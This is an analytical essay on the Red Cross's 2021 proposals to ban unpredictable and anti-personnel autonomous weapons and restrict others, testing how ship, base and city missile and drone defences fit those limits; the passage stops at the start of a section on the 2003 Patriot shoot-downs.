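# The Red Cross position on autonomous weapons (2021) and its limits for missile and drone defences

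## What did the Red Cross recommend in 2021, and why?

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention after a person activates it. Armed forces have long used such weapons for a few narrow tasks, mainly shooting down missiles and rockets heading for ships or bases. On 12 May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to adopt a treaty that would ban two kinds of AWS and restrict all others.

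The ICRC, founded in 1863, is a humanitarian organisation in Geneva that is independent of governments. Through the Geneva Conventions of 1949, states gave it a mandate to protect and assist people affected by armed conflict. It also helps to develop international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties to a war may fight and protects people who are not, or no longer, fighting. The ICRC cannot make that law, because only states can conclude treaties, but governments pay attention to its views on weapons. In Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, Frank Sauer of the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich called the 2021 announcement "potentially game-changing" and said the ICRC's stance had greatly affected the earlier bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines.

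### The weapon and the law

The ICRC (2021) distinguishes an AWS from other weapons by whether a person chooses the specific target. If a naval officer picks out an enemy frigate and launches a missile that steers itself there, the missile is not an AWS, however sophisticated its steering, because the officer chose the target. A weapon that the officer activates to strike any vessel of a certain type within an area of sea is an AWS, because nobody has chosen the specific ship. The officer may not know which ship it will hit, when, or exactly where. A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to be an AWS, and a landmine counts as a crude one.

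An AWS relies on a target profile, the generalized set of sensor readings that triggers a strike, instead of a human choice. Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, gives the example of an anti-vehicle mine whose profile is a pressure of more than 150 kilograms. Soldiers lay the mine for enemy vehicles, but a tractor will also set it off.

Three rules of IHL matter most here. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. They may not aim at civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting, or at soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check their targets,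 to keep civilian harm to a minimum, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

These rules bind people, who must apply them to each particular attack, and with an AWS they must do so in advance. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a legal paper that first appeared in October 2025, treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because no further human judgement is needed after that. (Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, as the paper acknowledges.) On this view, the commander must be satisfied before activation that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active. Nobody can make that judgement about a weapon with an open-ended range of possible targets, and the ICRC's proposals would mostly narrow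 that range.

### The three recommendations

The ICRC asked states for:

- a ban on unpredictable AWS, those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- a ban on anti-personnel AWS, those that someone designs or uses to apply force to people directly;
- restrictions on every other AWS, through limits on the type of target, on the duration, area and scale of use and on the situations of use, together with requirements for human supervision and timely deactivation.

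Most existing missile defences would come under the restrictions.

The ICRC had voiced concern about AWS since 2011 and had urged states since 2015 to agree on limits. By 2020 it had named the general types of limit it wanted, but had left open whether they should be binding rules, policy standards or shared practices. In its May 2021 paper, it called for binding rules. It reasoned that existing IHL does not answer every question that AWS raise, including ethical ones, and that new rules would bring legal certainty. The ICRC pointed out in later papers that states also disagree about what existing law already requires of an AWS.

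The ICRC did not ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One that the position drew on both advocacy groups, some of which wanted a total ban, and the US government, which had pushed for compliance with the existing laws of war. The ICRC has kept this middle position. According to Al-Monitor (2026), its representative Laurent Gisel still stressed in August 2026 that it sought bans on only two categories.

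### Weapons whose effects the user cannot foresee

The ban on unpredictable AWS builds on an existing rule. Customary IHL prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning those that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. Users can direct an AWS only by knowing what will trigger it and choosing a time and place where nothing but the intended target will do so. If they cannot anticipate the trigger, they cannot aim the weapon or confine the harm, and the ICRC compares using it to blind firing. They also could not explain afterwards why the weapon struck a particular person, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account for a violation.

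The ICRC worries most about machine learning. Machine-learning software derives its own rules from data, and even its developers may be unable to trace how a sensor reading leads to a strike. Some systems could also keep learning in use, so that the conditions for a strike change from those the lawyers reviewed and the commander expected. Swarms are similarly hard to predict, because craft that coordinate can behave in ways nobody programmed, and a commander can know only the probabilities of what they will do. The ICRC's legal paper concludes that machine-learning weapons of this sort would "likely be indiscriminate by nature".

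The inference from "opaque" to "indiscriminate" is questionable, because a trained model that no longer changes may behave consistently in thousands of trials even if its inner workings are obscure. Its user could then predict what it will hit without being able to explain why, but the ICRC wants users to be able to do both. One reason the ICRC gives for caution about reliability is that conditions in war differ from those in tests. Enemies hack systems, feed false signals to sensors and take other countermeasures, and an AWS may interact with other weapons in unforeseen ways. This is a good reason to test weapons under hostile conditions, but it is less clear that it justifies ruling out a weapon that has performed well in such tests.

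Another complaint is that "unpredictable" is vague. At the launch, Scharre predicted to Defense One that, if states took up the recommendations, they would soon be arguing about what makes an autonomous weapon unpredictable. The ICRC's own background paper describes all AWS as inherently unpredictable to some degree, so the ban depends on what "sufficiently" means.

The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, of 19 March 2024, tried to be more exact. Under its draft wording, an AWS escapes the ban only if it meets two conditions:

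1. The user can understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function in any normal or expected circumstances of use, and in particular what will trigger it to apply force.
2. The user can predict and limit the weapon's effects in all those circumstances, as IHL requires.

The anti-vehicle mine shows why the ICRC asks for both. A fuse that responds to 150 kilograms is easy to understand, but soldiers who lay the mine on an open road cannot tell whether an army lorry or a family car will reach it first.

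The new wording specifies what the user must foresee and in which circumstances, but not how sure the user must be. The standard in the explanatory note is "a reasonable degree of certainty", with no error rate or test procedure. Many IHL standards are no more precise, such as "excessive" and "feasible", and military lawyers apply them every day. But states review their own weapons, so two governments could examine the same system under this test and reach opposite conclusions.

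### Weapons that target people

The ICRC gives legal and ethical reasons for its other proposed ban. Legally, whether someone is a lawful target often depends on conduct, intention and circumstances, which a target profile cannot capture. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell them is still legally protected from attack, but one who means to help the enemy loses that protection while participating in hostilities. The two thefts look identical to a sensor. Similarly, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may move much like one about to shoulder it and fire. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards enemy lines for help.

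The problem is worse because the commander makes the legal assessment when activating the weapon, and a person's status can change within seconds. The ICRC adds that using anti-personnel AWS in swarms or in large numbers could breach the rule against denial of quarter (fighting so as to leave no survivors) if the weapons cannot recognise surrender or injury.

The ICRC concludes that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which AWS could target people without a significant risk of violations. It does not claim that every such use would be unlawful, which helps to explain why it wants a new prohibition instead of relying on existing rules. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also warns that police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

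The ICRC's ethical objection applies even if the sensors work well. It holds that a decision to kill is morally responsible only if a person deliberates about it. With an AWS, nobody deliberates about the particular killing, so nobody can choose to hold back when the law would permit the shot. An AWS also reduces the person targeted to sensor data, which the ICRC regards as a denial of human dignity. The ICRC calls the result "death by algorithm". In 2021 it knew of no anti-personnel AWS in use apart from landmines, and it hoped that states would act before others appeared, as they had with blinding lasers.

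### Does the ban cover a crewed tank?

The 2021 recommendation covered autonomous weapons that apply force "against persons". This could be read to include a missile that destroys a tank, since it usually kills the people inside. The ICRC's 2024 draft is narrower, covering an autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or one whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". Under this wording, the ban depends on what triggers the weapon. A weapon that searches for the shape and heat of a tank would fire in the same way if the tank were empty, so it seems to fall outside the ban. The same seems true of a weapon that responds to the radar signature of a crewed aircraft.

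This is an inference, but the ICRC's other statements support it. *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, the speech in which then-president Peter Maurer launched the position, named tanks and incoming missiles as examples of targets that the treaty might still allow. The legal paper lists tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships as military objectives by nature (objects that are military in themselves), which is the class of target the ICRC would allow for AWS. Its August 2026 working paper repeats the 2024 trigger wording and, a few lines earlier, gives tanks as an example of such objectives. If the ban covered crewed tanks, it would contradict the proposal to allow these targets. The phrase about presence, proximity or contact also echoes the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines, which does not ban anti-vehicle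 mines.

The ethical argument fits this boundary less well than the legal argument does. A tank remains a military objective over time, so a profile can represent it fairly reliably. But its crew still die because a sensor reading matched a pattern, and a weapon that responds to the tank's shape would not detect their attempt to surrender. The ICRC has long been aware of this problem. Article 36 quotes an earlier ICRC remark that anti-materiel weapons can kill people inside vehicles, ships and aircraft, and in a footnote to the 2021 paper the ICRC concedes that ethical concerns could extend to "inhabited military targets". The ICRC holds that these concerns are most acute when a weapon targets people directly. This is a difference of degree, but the draft treaty wording treats it as a sharp distinction.

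### Could AWS obey the law better than soldiers?

The best-known argument against a ban is that machines might one day spare more civilians than soldiers do. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, present it as a question for research. They report that misidentification by humans caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. In one incident, American soldiers mistook women and girls cutting grass with sickles for men with guns, and killed one and injured four of them. Fear, exhaustion and the expectation of meeting an enemy distort what soldiers see. An AWS has no such feelings, and because it has no life to protect, its designers can have it hold fire until it has gathered more information, even if the machine is lost as a result.

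In its 2021 paper, the ICRC argued that it is the people who use weapons who comply with the law, rather than the weapons. It therefore saw the proper comparison as between people who use ordinary weapons against targets they choose and people who use autonomous weapons against targets they do not specifically choose. Commanders already struggle to foresee and limit the effects of their attacks, and in the ICRC's view an autonomous weapon can only add to the difficulty, because its user knows less about what it will strike.

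Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this line of reasoning. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he challenged the idea that AWS are unacceptable because they are not human. He replied to critics of that article in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). The reply does not address the ICRC by name, but in one passage Heller discusses the comparison that the ICRC proposes. He asks what the moral case against AWS would be if their unpredictable errors killed fewer civilians than the predictable errors of soldiers using non-autonomous weapons.

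Heller is right on this narrow point. The ICRC shows that the user of an autonomous weapon knows less about each strike, but not that more civilians die as a result. The soldiers in Afghanistan did choose their targets. Even with the terms of the comparison changed, its outcome is still unknown.

However, the evidence on how well the machines perform is thin. Trabucco and Heller themselves noted in 2022 that nobody had systematically compared AWS with soldiers, and one of their examples of machine recognition is a security scanner that detects weapons on people walking through a doorway. Heller (2025) expects AWS to do well first in the air and at sea, and accepts that in close fighting in dense cities they may take decades to match soldiers, or may never match them. Heller would also put the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. A state could hardly meet that burden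 for an AWS whose behaviour it cannot predict, so the argument does little to weaken the case for the ICRC's first ban and applies mainly to the ban on targeting people.

That disagreement is largely about surrender. Heller maintains that IHL relies mostly on visible signs, such as a uniform, raised hands or a white flag, and that recognising them is a classification task that machines can learn. The ICRC denies that the signs are so consistent. Belgium and France, for example, take a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a request to talk. States could resolve that difference by agreeing on a signal, but better cameras will not resolve it.

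Other critics reject the comparison between humans and machines altogether. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, doubt that it advances the moral and legal debate. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, frame their argument to apply whether or not AWS outperform people. The ICRC's appeal to dignity doesn't depend on that question either. Trabucco and Heller consider this a weakness of the appeal, because if AWS did prove better at obeying the law, a ban would mean accepting more deaths so that humans could do the killing.

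## How do the limits on weapons aimed at objects work?

The two bans the ICRC proposes would not cover an autonomous weapon that is predictable and strikes only objects, but its users would still have to supervise it and limit its targets, the situations in which they use it, and the duration, area and scale of its use. The ICRC derives these requirements from its view that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon.

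### When does the attack begin?

Many of the rules that protect civilians apply to "attacks". Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so defensive fire counts. But the definition does not settle whether a weapon that fires ten times after one activation has carried out one attack or ten, and whether an attack begins when the user switches the weapon on or when something triggers it.

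Lawyers disagree on whether each engagement is a separate attack and on when an attack begins. The ICRC says each one is, and that all of them begin when the weapon is activated. In support, it cites the need for human judgement and Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

Even if an attack by an autonomous weapon system (AWS) were treated as starting when the weapon is triggered, the person who activates it would still have to judge the strike beforehand, because nobody reviews the strike when that happens.

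The ICRC requires every possible strike to be lawful, but it qualifies this standard by asking users to allow for changes that are relevant and reasonably foreseeable. No user could meet the standard if it were taken literally, because nobody can rule out every accident.

### Which objects may the weapon strike?

Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it passes two tests:

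1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it, in whole or in part, offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A warship or a military radar qualifies as a military objective by its nature. A hill may qualify by its location, a bridge by its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel by its use if troops are staying there. All other objects are civilian.

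The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to strike only objects that are military objectives by nature, partly because their status is more stable. If an army requisitions a civilian truck to carry soldiers to the front, the truck is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. It may be back in civilian use by the time an autonomous weapon finds it. Purpose is even harder to assess because it depends on what the enemy intends, which no target profile can capture. Under the law, attackers must also presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally used by civilians is civilian.

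Military objectives by nature are also easier to recognize. The ICRC contrasts an autonomous weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine with one that targets utility trucks used by enemy soldiers. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the first weapon, but civilians fleeing in similar trucks could easily trigger the second.

A strike on the right type of target can still be unlawful. The ICRC gives the example of an AWS set to engage a type of enemy troop carrier. Activating it would be an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. Striking a warship must also offer a definite military advantage at the time of the strike. The user therefore has to consider where and when the weapon will operate as well as what it will target.

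### Time, area, number of strikes and civilians

The longer an autonomous weapon stays active and the larger the area it covers, the more the situation can change after the user has assessed it. The ICRC argued in 2021 that limiting both duration and area helps users foresee the effects of an attack and supervise the weapon. Militaries already use most autonomous weapons in autonomous mode only for short periods, and many of these weapons stay in one place.

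The rule of proportionality is also hard to apply, because the user must weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing where or when the strike will happen. The advantage may vary too, because destroying identical radars at different stages of a battle can bring very different benefits.

A cap on the number of engagements helps keep this assessment manageable. Several states, including the United Kingdom and the United States, hold that the advantage should be judged across an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts that coordinated strikes can be judged together in this way, provided the whole is a finite event with defined limits. For example, an armed force might send loitering weapons, which circle until they find a target, against radars as part of an assault on an enemy's air defences. It could consider that wider assault when judging the advantage of each strike. Unrelated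 strikes each need their own justification.

Keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians addresses two dangers. A bus may trigger a weapon designed to strike personnel carriers, and a strike on a real personnel carrier may kill people nearby. Better target recognition would reduce only the first danger. The ICRC's examples of suitable places are the high seas far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, a fenced military compound, and airspace from which civilian aircraft can effectively and legitimately be excluded. Cities are the hardest case because damage to infrastructure there can also indirectly harm people far from the strike.

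The need for supervision follows from the duty to do everything feasible to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The supervisor needs to see what is happening and be able to stop the weapon in time. In the ICRC's view, a technical feature such as automatic deactivation does not in itself fulfil the duty to take precautions. Nor can users excuse a failure to take precautions by saying the weapon fires too fast for anyone to intervene. If they could feasibly reduce civilian harm by using another weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, the law may require them to choose it.

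### An invented example

A simple calculation shows how much time and area can matter. Suppose a navy sets an AWS to strike enemy drone boats, and civilian boats sometimes enter the area. All the numbers here are invented. The expected number of wrongful strikes, meaning strikes on civilian boats, is:

civilian entries per km² per hour × area in km² × hours × chance of misidentification

Suppose there are 0.005 civilian entries per km² per hour, and the weapon misidentifies 1% of the boats that enter.

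| | Large area, long period | Small area, short period |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 100 km² | 10 km² |
| Time active | 24 hours | 10 minutes |
| Expected civilian entries | 12 | about 0.008 |
| Expected wrongful strikes | 0.12 | about 0.00008 |

The first deployment would produce about one wrongful strike in every eight missions, and the second about one in every 12,000. The smaller area reduces the risk by a factor of 10, and the shorter time by a factor of 144.

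Shorter activation periods reduce risk because they give a person repeated chances to check for civilians and to keep the weapon off if any are near. A crew that reactivated the weapon every ten minutes, all day, without looking at the sea would create the same total risk as one that left it on.

The other limits also reduce the expected number of wrongful strikes. Choosing targets that are easy to recognize lowers the chance of misidentification, and operating far from shipping lanes lowers the number of entries. A supervisor who caught nine out of ten errors in time would cut the expected number of wrongful strikes by a further factor of ten.

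A cap on engagements hardly changes the expected number of wrongful strikes in this example, which is far below one even for the larger deployment. The cap matters if the estimates are wrong. Suppose a fault missed in testing makes the software misidentify every local fishing boat. The larger deployment would then be expected to hit all 12 boats, but a cap of two engagements would stop it after two.

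The model leaves out a good deal:

- Civilian traffic does not arrive evenly. A fishing fleet may come through all at once.
- Errors may not be independent, and bad weather or enemy deception can raise the error rate.
- All wrongful strikes count equally, whether the boat is empty or carries 200 passengers.
- Civilians whom a strike on a genuine target would harm do not appear at all.

IHL also sets no permitted number of wrongful strikes, so a low estimate cannot by itself make an attack lawful. The estimate can only help a commander see which limits matter most.

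### Precedents in the rules on mines and cluster munitions

States have previously restricted weapons that their targets trigger. In 1907 they agreed on rules for naval contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Some rules required mines to become harmless if the user lost control of them, and another limited where and for what purpose they could be used. Amended Protocol II requires measures such as fencing and monitoring to protect civilians from landmines, and limits how long some mines may remain active.

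The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small bombs, called submunitions. It exempts certain munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. These conditions resemble the ICRC's limits on scale and its proposed safeguards for weapons that nobody can switch off.

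The history of landmines also shows that restrictions may not be enough. Most states decided that the 1996 rules on anti-personnel mines were too weak and banned these mines in 1997, while anti-vehicle mines remained lawful under restrictions. The ICRC wants roughly the same division for AWS. The comparison is imperfect, though, because armed forces have used mines with far fewer limits than other AWS, most of which have a human supervisor.

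None of the treaties the ICRC cites limits a weapon to targets that are military objectives by nature. The ICRC bases that limit on current practice, in which armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. It wants to make this practice binding before armed forces start using autonomous weapons against other targets.

### How the wording changed

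In June 2020 the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study of what human control over autonomous weapons means in practice. The ICRC listed the study among the reports behind its position. The ICRC has since changed the wording of the limits in several ways, first in its March 2024 submission and then in the original edition of its 2025 legal paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*.

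| Limit | May 2021 | March 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Limits "such as" military objectives by nature | Only military objectives by nature | Only military objectives by nature |
| Time and area | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Scale | Limited | Limited number of engagements | Limited scale, including the number of engagements |
| Civilians | Limits "such as" use only where none are present | Limits that include avoiding concentrations of civilians | Use only where none are present |
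| Supervision | Effective supervision and timely intervention and deactivation | The same, "to the maximum extent feasible" | The same, "to the maximum extent feasible" |
| If nobody can intervene in time | No separate rule | Self-destruction or self-neutralization, with backup self-deactivation | Self-destruction or self-neutralization, with backup self-deactivation |

The limit on targets became stricter in 2024, when the restriction to military objectives by nature changed from an example to a rule. The limit concerning civilians became looser, then stricter. The 2024 wording might allow an AWS to operate near a lone fishing boat, because the boat is not a concentration of civilians, but the 2025 wording would not.

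In 2021 the ICRC asked for effective supervision without saying what should happen if it was impossible. Since 2024 it has accepted that supervision may not always be feasible, but it says a weapon that nobody can stop in time must then be able to destroy or neutralize itself. This protects civilians only partly, because a mechanism that disables the weapon after its mission prevents later accidents but not a mistaken strike during the mission.

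The August 2026 working paper has a narrower purpose. It comments on a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses AWS under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty framework. The ICRC calls the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations and asks states to keep its measures on human judgement and control. It also proposes adding a ban on anti-personnel AWS and a rule restricting AWS to military objectives by nature.

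The second addition would restore a limit that states had removed. An earlier draft, which Article 36 (2025) commented on, restricted AWS to military objectives by nature. By 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) referred only to "military objects", a looser phrase that could arguably cover a requisitioned truck.

The December text contains most of the other types of limit, on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements, but in weaker form. It lists them as measures that states "should" take. One measure is timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruction or similar mechanism, so a state could rely on the mechanism alone even where human intervention was feasible. Another would confine AWS to a defined perimeter to make civilian harm less likely, but would not require that civilians be absent.

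The ICRC did not ask for that requirement in August 2026, but it has not necessarily abandoned it. The working paper refers readers to the legal paper for more detail on what a treaty should add. The ICRC's June advocacy paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), still calls for unspecified limits on the situations of use. The ICRC seems to have prioritised the ban on targeting people and the limit on types of target.

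### Must a person approve each shot?

No version of the ICRC's proposals requires a person to approve each shot. A weapon that fires only after such approval is not an AWS under the ICRC's definition, so a general approval requirement would in effect ban all AWS. The supervisor's role is to watch the weapon and stop it if necessary.

In its 2024 submission, the ICRC explained that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon at every stage, but does require human control over the weapon's effects in each specific attack. The ICRC also suggested that a treaty could exempt weapons with an autonomous mode from the restrictions while their users operate them non-autonomously. The AWS limits would then no longer apply to a crew that switched to a mode in which a person ordered every shot, though the ordinary rules of IHL still would.

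In some attacks, the existing duty to take precautions might still require human approval before a strike, if getting it were feasible and would reduce civilian harm. Commanders would have to decide this case by case.

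## Do missile and drone defences fit within the limits?

The ICRC based its limits largely on how armed forces already use missile defences, so most of these defences fit within them, at least at sea and on isolated bases, but autonomous defences against drones over cities do not fit well.

In its legal paper, the ICRC names two kinds of defensive weapon that are AWS or have a mode that makes them AWS. One is the close-in weapon system (CIWS), a short-range and usually radar-guided weapon that shoots down incoming missiles. The other is the active protection system, which destroys rockets and missiles just before they hit a tank. The ICRC points to current practice as evidence that armed forces can restrain such weapons, since they mostly use AWS where there are no civilians and almost always with a supervisor who can step in. It adds that these practices do not settle every humanitarian,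 ethical and legal concern.

Defensive weapons get no exemption, because every interception also counts as an "attack" under IHL.

At an expert meeting recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), some participants thought it unwise to define autonomous weapons so broadly that the term covers weapons that states already accept as lawful. They wanted any regulation to use a narrower definition. The ICRC answered that it was not using the broad definition to propose a ban, and that experience with existing weapons could show where the limits should be.

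### How the weapons work and how much time they leave

A radar picks up an object. A computer tracks it, works out where it is heading and compares its speed, course and other readings with the target profile. If the object matches and threatens the protected site, the system aims and fires.

A speaker at the ICRC meeting described these steps for C-RAM, a system that protects military bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. Its computer constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out "engagement zones", the only places where the system will fire. Rounds that miss destroy themselves. The commander decides when to activate the system, watches it and can switch it off at any time. Trophy, an Israeli tank protection system, uses radar to find incoming munitions. If its computer calculates that one will hit the vehicle, Trophy fires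 a burst of small metal balls.

How long a person has to intervene depends on the threat's speed and on how far away the radar first detects it. For a missile skimming the waves, the curve of the Earth limits that distance. A standard approximation is:

radar horizon in km ≈ 4.1 × (√radar height + √missile height), with heights in metres

A radar 16 metres above the sea can therefore detect a missile flying at a height of 4 metres when it is about 25 km away. The table applies this distance and some rounded, assumed values to five threats.

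| Threat | Speed | Distance | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic anti-ship missile | 300 m/s | 25 km | 83 seconds |
| Supersonic anti-ship missile | 700 m/s | 25 km | 36 seconds |
| Mortar bomb | 100 m/s over the ground | 3.5 km | 35 seconds |
| Rocket-propelled grenade fired at a tank | 250 m/s | 100 m | 0.4 seconds |
| Propeller-driven attack drone | 50 m/s | 5 km | 100 seconds |

The time for shooting is shorter. If a ship's gun has a range of 2 km, a subsonic missile covers that distance in about seven seconds and a supersonic one in about three. The crew can use the preceding minute to judge whether the contact is a missile, but once the missile is in range, they can do little except stop the gun.

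A tank crew cannot veto a defensive shot that must be fired within half a second, so its only practical choice is whether to have the system on. The ICRC describes tank protection systems as allowing the user to cancel or suspend an attack, but against a grenade fired at close range this can only mean switching the system off before the next shot. SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the 2020 study written with the ICRC, is more exact in saying that users keep the discretion not to shoot only if a supervisor has both the time and a mechanism to intervene.

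### A ship's CIWS on the open sea

If a frigate is far from any shipping lane and its crew expects a missile attack, its close-in weapon system (CIWS) should pass the test of predictability. The ICRC noted in June 2026 that air defences generally use simple, rule-based software, and that ships' anti-missile systems generally operate in controlled environments. The weapon is also not aimed at people. SIPRI and the ICRC suggested that uncrewed, purely military targets such as missiles, rockets and drones might be an exception to the strictest ethical objection, which would require a person to reason about every use of force.

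Missiles are a type of target that the ICRC lists among military objectives by nature. The crew can limit autonomous mode to the period of danger, and the weapon's short range keeps the area small. The ICRC gives the high seas away from shipping as one example of a place without civilians. A supervisor can also switch the weapon off.

The ICRC does not certify individual weapons, so the conclusion that this one meets the limits is an inference. That conclusion also depends on the target profile. Short-range defences can engage aircraft and fast boats as well as missiles, and a fast boat may belong to a smuggler or a fisherman. To stay within the limits, the crew would have to restrict the autonomous mode to missiles and decide for itself whether to fire at boats.

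### A rocket and mortar defence beside a town

C-RAM does well on the first three tests. Unguided rockets and mortar bombs follow paths that a computer can calculate, the target profile does not represent people, and the ICRC's examples of military objectives by nature include projectiles. The system protects a fixed site, and the speaker at the 2016 meeting said it operated for limited periods.

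The difficulty is that the system may endanger people in the town. A fenced military compound is one of the ICRC's examples of a suitable place, but the rounds leave the compound, and fragments of whatever they hit may land outside it too. Self-destructing rounds and engagement zones reduce the danger. According to the same speaker, nobody had reported civilian harm from the system in 11 years. That is encouraging, but the record covers only reported incidents and does not show how many of those bases stood beside towns.

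The ICRC's 2025 wording confines autonomous weapons to situations without civilians. Read literally, it would allow the base to use the autonomous mode only if its engagement zones kept rounds and debris away from homes. This is an inference, but the ICRC's reasoning supports it. One stated purpose of the limit is to keep civilians out of the area a strike affects, and that area includes the ground beneath an interception.

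If a rocket is heading for the barracks, shooting it down over the town may protect soldiers but harm civilians. The commander must weigh that harm against the military advantage before activating the system. If the rocket is heading for the town, shooting it down will usually make civilians safer.

Participants at the meeting asked whether C-RAM's speed left time to intervene. The recorded answer was that the system operated for limited periods. This reduces the opportunities for error but does not give anyone more time to stop a particular shot.

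### A counter-drone system over a city

A city facing nightly drone raids might defend itself with guns and interceptor drones that can select targets without human approval. Whether such a system is predictable depends mainly on its software. It does not target people as long as its target profile excludes crewed aircraft.

Under the target test, a factory-built attack drone with a warhead counts as a military objective by nature, as the ICRC says enemy weapons do. A commercial quadcopter is harder to classify. If soldiers use an unmodified one to watch enemy positions, it seems to be a military objective only by its use, like the requisitioned bus, later returned to civilian service, in the ICRC's August 2026 paper. A journalist or surveyor may fly the same model. If soldiers have fitted one with explosives, a lawyer could argue that it has become a weapon and so a military objective by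 nature, but a radar may not be able to distinguish it from an unmodified one.

The ICRC's lists of military objectives by nature do not include commercial drones. Its proposed rule would therefore seem to bar a system from autonomously shooting down unmodified quadcopters, even those guiding artillery fire. Defenders could still shoot them down if a person chose each target. Banning civilian flights would make mistakes rarer, but would not turn a commercial drone into a military objective by nature. A profile based on suspicious behaviour would not do so either, since flying towards a barracks is evidence of the drone's use rather than its nature.

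The defender's best objection is that armies use commercial drones because they are cheap, so a rule that protects a type of drone also helps an enemy who flies it. A reply consistent with the ICRC's reasoning is that IHL presumes, in case of doubt, that an object normally used by civilians is civilian. A target profile that fits every quadcopter of one model cannot resolve that doubt.

Limits on time and area are easier to meet. Defenders can activate the system for one raid and one sector at a time, and the ICRC sets no maximum duration or area.

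#### Would the rule leave cities undefended?

Read literally, the limit to situations without civilians would prohibit autonomous air defence over any inhabited city. The ICRC's milder 2024 wording, about avoiding concentrations of civilians, seems to have the same result. The legal paper contains no exception for defending cities. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, also quotes the limit without such an exception.

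Prohibiting these weapons where civilians are present would be awkward, because they are meant to protect those civilians. Letting a drone through may kill more people than shooting it down. Additional Protocol I also requires states, to the maximum extent feasible, to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations.

The ICRC's main worry about populated areas also applies less to air defence than to ground combat. It fears that an AWS will confuse civilians with military targets, but a system that targets fast objects in the sky will not mistake people on the ground for them. The remaining dangers are that it hits a civilian aircraft or drone, or that people are hit by missed rounds or by wreckage, which may still carry an explosive charge. The first danger might justify limiting autonomous fire to closed airspace, which the ICRC gives as an example of a suitable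 environment, but this would not protect people on the ground from falling debris.

The ICRC's texts leave two ways to defend the city. The defenders can place the autonomous zones over open water or empty land on the approaches, where wreckage is unlikely to hurt anyone. Over the city, they can have a person approve each shot, so the restrictions on autonomous weapons would not apply. On the ICRC's view of precautions, the law may already require human approval where it is feasible and would reduce civilian harm.

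This argument is strong when the target is a single slow drone. An operator with 100 seconds to impact has time to look at a camera image, check for aircraft and perhaps wait until the drone is over a park. The argument is weaker if requiring approval would let more drones through, because what is feasible depends on humanitarian and military circumstances, including the people whom a missed drone would kill.

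The ICRC did not ask for the limit on civilian presence in its August 2026 proposals for the draft text, so states would have room to write an exception for city defence. An exception for anything called "defensive" would be too broad, because an army could also call a weapon guarding a captured town defensive. A narrower exception could cover defence against uncrewed munitions already heading for a populated area and require the defenders to keep debris away from people where feasible.

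### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Human approval protects civilians only if the person giving it can recognize a mistake. This safeguard failed in the 2003 Iraq war, when American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members.

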